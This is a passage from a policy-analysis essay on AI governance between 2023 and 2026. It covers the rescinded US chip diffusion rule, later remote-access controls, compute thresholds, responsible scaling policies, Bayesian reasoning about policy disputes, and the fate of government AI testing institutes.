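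The security conditions may have been unworkable as well. Glueck wrote that providers with the worldwide approval would have to meet FedRAMP High, a US government standard that requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction, so no foreign site could pass. Oracle also argued that excluded buyers would turn to Chinese cloud companies and models such as DeepSeek's R1, using larger numbers of weaker chips. But R1 was in development before the rule and came out within days of it, so its success did not test the new limits. Oracle conceded that Chinese technology might be inferior "for now".

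Governments in the middle group objected mainly to being placed there. Turkel reports for the Hudson Institute that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all members of NATO and the EU, warned that the rule risked dividing the EU's single market. A company in Germany could buy chips freely, but a competitor in Estonia could not. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip research firm, pointed out that the middle group included both Yemen and Singapore, which is allowed to buy American F-35 fighters. Harithas warned that, in the longer term, some of these countries might band together and follow a "Third Way" instead of choosing between the United States and China.

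### The announcement of May 2025

By early May the Trump administration had signalled that it would replace the rule with something simpler, but it had reportedly not made a final decision, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). On 13 May the Department of Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

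Complaints from abroad supported the third reason. The announcement included no figures on costs or lost sales to support the other two. It also contained no denial that China was getting American chips through other countries. On the same day, BIS published guidance on how companies could prevent diversion, with warnings about using Huawei's Ascend chips and letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

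The promised replacement did not arrive for 18 months, and the rule formally remained in the regulations until then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this left companies unsure whether some parts of it still applied. Tom's Hardware reported that, during this period, Commerce confirmed it was preparing new export rules for AI chips but denied that the Diffusion Framework was coming back.

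### The concerns that returned

Concern about foreign access to closed models was the first to return, and it led to a harsher restriction. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, BIS directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because there might be a way around their safeguards against cyberattacks. The Diffusion Framework had restricted where companies could store a model's weights but had deliberately not restricted ordinary use over the internet.

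A BIS rule on remote access to chips followed in November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that it would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

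"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. The Diffusion Framework's test for rented computing power was whether a customer could train a model with 10^26 operations, which would take more than ten years on 760 H100s. The new threshold is therefore far lower, but it applies only to customers from the embargoed countries and Macau, whereas the old test covered customers from the whole middle group.

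The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. All five countries had been in the middle group in 2025. BIS cited the risk of diversion, as it had for the worldwide requirement, but this time it named particular countries and set no national caps.

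According to Morrison Foerster's summary, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, and the worldwide reach of the rule that applies American law to chips made abroad with American technology. Oracle had complained that BIS asked for comments on the Diffusion Framework only after issuing it, and BIS did the same with the new rule. The new rule took effect three days after its public filing, while the Diffusion Framework had given companies four months to comply.

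### Why four months proved so little

The Diffusion Framework never operated, because companies did not have to comply before 15 May 2025, and by then BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. Exports technically counted against the national limits from January, but those limits covered the period to the end of 2027, so a country could have bought chips for years before reaching one. The approved-operator scheme would also have needed time for applications, reviews and construction.

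To judge the rule, researchers would have had to learn whether smuggling fell, whether middle-group governments offered security assurances to double their limits, and whether buyers turned to Huawei. None of this could have shown up in four months. Smuggling is hidden, so reported cases might fall only because smugglers had become more careful. Sales figures from those months would also be misleading, because buyers who expect a limit have a reason to order early.

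The period did show that allied governments disliked the ranking and that large companies were willing to fight it in public. These political drawbacks were real, but it is unclear whether the security benefits would have outweighed them. The return of similar controls in 2026 shows that a second administration, hostile to the first one's approach, also came to see remote access and diversion as serious problems, but not that capping Poland at 50,000 chips would have reduced them.

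The November rule may provide more evidence, if it lasts. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If Chinese developers lose that computing power and cannot replace it, the case for controlling remote access will look stronger. If they switch to domestic chips or to providers that American exporters cannot trace, Oracle's warning will look more credible than it did in 2025.

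## What the disputes show about the research behind each idea

The chip rule ended before anyone could learn whether it worked, so its withdrawal is poor evidence about the research behind it. Some of the other disputes are more informative. The table compares the cases, with the two compute thresholds in separate rows because their histories differ.

| Idea | Time from proposal to adoption | Evidence at adoption | Caveats stated | Ground of dispute | What changed | Status in December 2026 |
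|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US threshold, 10^26 operations | 194 days from the first RAND testimony, 41 from the second | Practical reasons to use compute; nothing tying danger to the figure | Crude proxy; the figure would age | Misses small models; government overreach | Repeal, January 2025 | Survives in California law; New York follows in January 2027 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 operations | 9 days from Spain's draft to the agreed figure | Which models were then the largest | An approximation that needs updating | Too low for some critics, too high for others | Nothing in the figure itself | In force |
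| Claims about biological weapons | About 6 weeks from the MIT preprint to the companies' testing promises | A class exercise without a comparison group; secret company tests | Chatbots could not yet reliably guide a novice | No measure of uplift over a search engine | Officials declined to restrict open weights | Unsettled; companies still test and filter |
| Responsible scaling policies | None at Anthropic, which adopted first; 83 days from METR's post to OpenAI's policy | An argument about incentives | Rivals might race ahead; tests were new | No stated level of acceptable risk; ambiguous tests | Competitor clauses; Anthropic dropped its pause commitment | Several laws require a written framework |
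| Manhattan Project for AGI | 5 months from the best-known essay on the idea | Signs that China wants to catch up in AI, but not of a state AGI programme | None | Factual errors; might provoke China | Other requests moved ahead of it | Congress has not acted |
| Worldwide chip rule | 20 months from a think-tank paper on rented chips | Research on smuggling and remote access; none for the limits | Compute is only a "reasonable proxy" | Arbitrary limits; ranking of allies | Withdrawal before companies had to comply | Narrower controls since November 2026 |

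Speed alone explains little about whether these ideas lasted, though the six cases in the table are too few to establish a pattern. European negotiators settled on their figure nine days after Spain's draft, and it is still the law. The chip rule lasted four months, although some of its ideas had circulated for 20 months.

### Sorting the disputes

People may come to dispute an adopted idea because:

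- a caveat its authors had stated came true;
- a flaw they had missed appeared;
- circumstances changed;
- politics reversed the policy;
- there was little research to test in the first place.

A dispute clearly counts against the researchers only when it reveals a flaw they missed. If they had warned of the problem, their work looks better, and any blame falls on officials who ignored the warning.

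The case for using compute came with caveats that later proved correct. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, warned about better algorithms three months before Biden's order. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advised California's expert group to expect any threshold to become obsolete. They wrote that without updates, a law could miss models that legislators meant to cover, burden models that had turned out to be manageable, or both.

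The specific thresholds had little research behind them. Weil and colleagues defend thresholds by comparing them to speed limits, which are useful even though the choice between 65 and 66 miles an hour is arbitrary. That comparison justifies small differences, but the American and European thresholds differ tenfold, and a gap that large needs an explanation.

OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared nine months after the EU settled its threshold and eleven months after Biden's order, so reasoning models are a change in circumstances. Heim and Koessler had not expected such a jump, which is a weakness in their paper, but not in the research available to officials in 2023. The repeal of the American threshold was political.

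The claims about biological weapons are harder to classify. The abstract of the MIT class exercise drew a conclusion that the study could not support, because it had no comparison group. But the broader claim that chatbots would help people make such weapons did not depend on that exercise, and later trials have neither confirmed nor refuted it. That claim belongs with the ideas that had little research behind them.

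Leicht (2024) is harsher in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. He writes that pathogens were an attractive way to make AI risk tangible to policymakers, that some policymakers became more alarmed than the evidence justified, and that advocates lost credibility when later studies found limited risk. He names no official who reacted this way, and he wrote before the 2026 tests in which AI clearly helped experts with written plans. But if he is right about the lost credibility, the same officials may now discount better evidence.

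Responsible scaling policies are the hardest case to classify, because they could defensibly go in any of three categories. METR had warned that cautious companies might slow down while others raced ahead, and that caveat came true. Anthropic blamed slow governments and a shift in federal policy, which would be a change in circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he and METR overestimated how much capability tests would reveal, which would be a missed flaw.

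METR had also called the science of testing very new, but its worry was that tests would miss warning signs or raise false alarms. It did not foresee the long "grey zone" that Karnofsky expects, in which companies can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. A company in that position has no good evidence for invoking METR's escape clause, so the clause no longer works as a remedy for the problem METR did foresee.

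The promise to pause therefore belongs with the missed flaws. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was as inconclusive as Karnofsky says. His account also suits Anthropic, his employer, because ambiguous tests are a more flattering reason to drop a promise than the cost of keeping it. The safeguards that companies built under these policies should be judged separately, because they could be worth having even if the promise to pause was badly designed.

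The call for an AGI Manhattan Project was one of the ideas with little research to test. Critics found factual errors in the commission's chapter, but correcting them all would not have changed the strength of the recommendation, because the chapter contained no argument for an AGI programme that the errors could have undermined.

The chip rule ended for political reasons. The research on smuggling and rented chips held up fairly well, since an administration hostile to the rule later acted on the same problems. But no published research supported the rule's national limits.

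### How much a dispute should change an opinion

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how much a dispute reveals about the research behind an idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments adopt 100 ideas, 50 based on sound research and 50 on unsound research. Critics contest 60 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second.

- Sound and contested: 50 × 0.6 = 30
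- Unsound and contested: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- Chance that a contested idea is unsound: 40 ÷ (30 + 40) ≈ 57 percent

An observer would have put the chance at 50 percent before hearing of the dispute. The dispute raises it only to 57 percent, because critics contest most ideas of both kinds.

Now suppose that a flaw the authors missed turns up in 10 percent of the sound ideas and 50 percent of the unsound ones.

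- Sound, with a missed flaw: 50 × 0.1 = 5
- Unsound, with a missed flaw: 50 × 0.5 = 25
- Chance that an idea with a missed flaw is unsound: 25 ÷ (5 + 25) ≈ 83 percent

A missed flaw is much stronger evidence that research is unsound than a dispute is. Missed flaws are five times as common in unsound work as in sound work, while disputes are only a third more common.

Critics contested every idea in the table, so a dispute alone cannot help rank them. Only the MIT exercise and the promise to pause have the kind of flaw that would justify the larger change. Even then, the 83 percent applies only to the part of the research that contained the flaw. For example, METR's warning about competition could be sound even if its assumption about tests was not.

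The result also depends on how hard critics look. These policies were prominent and had determined opponents, who may find flaws that would go unnoticed in a quieter field. If critics found a missed flaw in 30 percent of sound work rather than 10 percent, the chance that the research was unsound would be 62.5 percent.

If critics look for a missed flaw in an idea and find none, confidence in the idea should rise. With the original numbers, 45 sound and 25 unsound ideas have no such flaw, so the chance that one of these ideas is unsound falls to about 36 percent. Confidence in the AGI proposal and the chip limits should not rise for this reason, because the commission and the Commerce Department had published too little of their reasoning for critics to search it for flaws.

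### Why ideas with little evidence got through

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who thought that public problems, expert proposals and political events normally develop separately. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) reviews the research that grew out of this account and warns that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence.

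Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention can shift quickly, but experts usually need a long time to discuss and modify a proposal. Most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Policy & Politics, 2018) argues that by the time people notice a problem, it is too late to start working on a solution. Successful advocates therefore prepare a solution first and then look for a problem it fits.

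In 2023, advocates of compute thresholds had a proposal ready, but experts had discussed it in public for only months. According to Policy & Politics, advocates have more opportunity to import ready-made solutions outside the US federal government. Spain's negotiators probably imported one when they used the American figure in their draft, and California's legislators did so the following year. But an imported number can no longer serve its original purpose in some settings, as happened with 10^26 in a European definition based on the most advanced existing models.

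A proposal can also meet the conditions for adoption without being right. Signé lists three such conditions, identified by Cairney and Zahariadis: technical feasibility, fit with prevailing values and acceptable cost. The list does not include strong evidence that the proposal works. A reporting threshold easily met all three in 2023. The AGI project might have cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may help explain why Congress never funded it.

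Companies had unusual influence during this window. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, argue that the launch of ChatGPT further concentrated power in large technology companies, which used that power to reshape policy. A company was involved in responsible scaling policies before the public debate about them began. FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* notes that METR had helped Anthropic write its policy and had tested its model Claude before release. This gave the proposal practical detail, but outsiders could criticise METR's explanation of the idea only after a company had adopted it.

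Leicht thinks that advocates should have asked for less in 2023. Rules about future dangers impose paperwork at once, while any benefit comes later and is hard to see, so opponents organise quickly. He would have waited until the risks were more tangible, but concedes that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive without warning. In 2026, the administration that had repealed Biden's order arranged its own model reviews. That supports his view that advocates would get another chance, but it is impossible to tell whether the early attempts made the later ones easier or harder.

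### Two views of revision

One view is that the rules were provisional and the later changes show them working as intended. There is good evidence that revision is normal. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2016) followed 183 rules written by three US agencies, which regulate the environment, workplace safety and communications. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the rules at least once, making 462 revisions in all.

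When agencies revise most of their rules, a revision reveals little about the original research. For example, if agencies revised 73 percent of rules based on sound research and every rule based on unsound research, learning that a rule had been revised would raise a 50 percent chance that its research was unsound to only about 58 percent (1 ÷ 1.73).

The comparison makes the AI rules look somewhat better than they should. Many of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues counted were small, and the histories they studied covered decades. The workplace safety agency once changed an "of" to an "or" in a table. Another correction replaced "should" with "shall", which apparently turned advice about concrete construction into a legal duty. Anthropic, by contrast, removed its policy's central promise after 29 months, and the Commerce Department abandoned the chip rule's main limits after four months.

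Supporters of this view can also point out that the people who wrote these commitments expected them to change. The Seoul pledge, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments*, said the companies' approaches might change because the science was still developing. Karnofsky says he always thought of Anthropic's first policy as a "v1", and complains that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow". He says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

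The opposing view is that advocates overstated the evidence for the ideas. The LessWrong copy of METR's 2023 post, probably the original version, opens by calling responsible scaling policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. The version now on METR's site opens by saying that the policies would reduce risks but that voluntary commitments will not be enough. Both statements could be true, but a legislator who read only the first would have had a stronger reason to leave matters to the companies.

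The placement of Anthropic's promise had a similar effect. The second version of its policy displayed the "public commitment" prominently, but Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause was in a footnote. Even when a policy states that it will change, this kind of placement can mislead people about which parts are likely to change.

Asking whether an idea's authors had planned to reconsider it, and whether new evidence led to the change, can help decide between these views. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) used a similar test in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. They looked for programmes that had committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and had systematically collected new facts for the purpose. Only five of 32 reported US initiatives to review rules qualified. The rest included some that changed rules without learning anything new and some that gathered evidence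 but left the rules as they were.

Their best example is the US standard for particles in the air, which the law requires to be reviewed every five years. Environmental officials summarise the research, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. The government also paid for a ten-year research programme to address gaps in knowledge. As evidence grew that small particles did the most harm, the Environmental Protection Agency moved from measuring all suspended particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres, then added limits for those under 2.5. Even here, reviews missed their deadlines, and some began only after lawsuits.

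By that test, most of the AI policies did badly:

- Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to update the threshold but set no date, and the department never changed it.
- The European Commission published a detailed study of its threshold and has kept the figure, so it has learned without changing the rule.
- The Commerce Department abandoned the chip rule without learning whether it worked.
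- Anthropic changed its policy partly because of test results, and published its reasons. It comes closest to planned adaptation, but the company both interprets the evidence and sets the requirements, jobs that the air programme keeps apart.

The promise to pause therefore fits the view that advocates oversold their ideas, while much of the work on Anthropic's safeguards fits the view that provisional rules were improving. The European threshold fits neither view, because it was openly presented as an approximation and the problem is that nobody has revised it.

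Legislators have reasons not to make laws easy to revise. Weil and colleagues mention companies' need for predictable rules, the fear that an agency will extend its powers, and state agencies' lack of expertise. They suggest reviews at fixed intervals by a body with the necessary staff and information. The law could also limit updates, for instance to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. California will hold yearly reviews starting by January 2027, but the legislature still has to pass any change.

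### Two ideas that largely lasted

Government AI testing institutes have survived with much less opposition. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman asked senators for tests of dangerous capabilities. Leicht calls them the main success of the period because they built expertise and mostly avoided party politics. Affected companies had little reason to fight an office that only tested models.

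The institutes also depended less on disputed research. A government has to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate before it can set a threshold, but it can open a testing institute once it agrees that the dangers should be studied. The evidence about biological weapons was too weak to be a good reason to restrict open models, which made it worth funding better tests.

Both countries dropped "safety" from their offices' names in 2025. The American office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change and called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The office stayed within NIST, the government's standards agency, which described it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

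Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. They can both be partly right, since the office kept testing models while the government changed its reasons for wanting the tests. The office survived partly because its work could serve different goals, so its survival is weaker evidence that the original idea was sound.

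The American office also lacks a firm legal basis. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. By November the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That name probably follows from a September order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use.

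PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House did not publish the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Even an institute that lasts for years can lose much of its value if politicians influence its findings or outsiders cannot see how it tests.

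Incident reporting has also lasted. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents, and California and New York adopted reporting duties after the fight over SB 1047. Regulators can require reporting without forecasting when models will become dangerous. It costs a company little until something goes wrong, and the public can easily see why the government would want to know. Leicht's complaint that costs are immediate and benefits distant applies much less here than to licensing or limits on training.

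Other fields have long used evidence from experience in this way. Two of the five programmes that McCray and colleagues selected were aircraft safety and the monitoring of drugs after they reach the market. AI incident reports could provide similar evidence for setting compute thresholds. If the serious incidents reported to California all involve a few of the largest models, legislators would have a reason to raise the threshold and exempt the rest.

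The state laws use the disputed threshold to decide which developers must report. If a smaller model causes harm, its developer may not have to tell the state, so the reports will make small models look safer than they are. Officials would also need reports from developers below the threshold to learn whether it is in the right place.

The record is also short, since California's duty has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not started. A lack of opposition does not prove that an idea is sound, either. With the invented numbers above, critics leave 20 sound ideas and 10 unsound ones uncontested, so a third of the uncontested ideas are unsound. The true share could be higher for ideas like these, which require so little of companies that few people have reason to look for faults.
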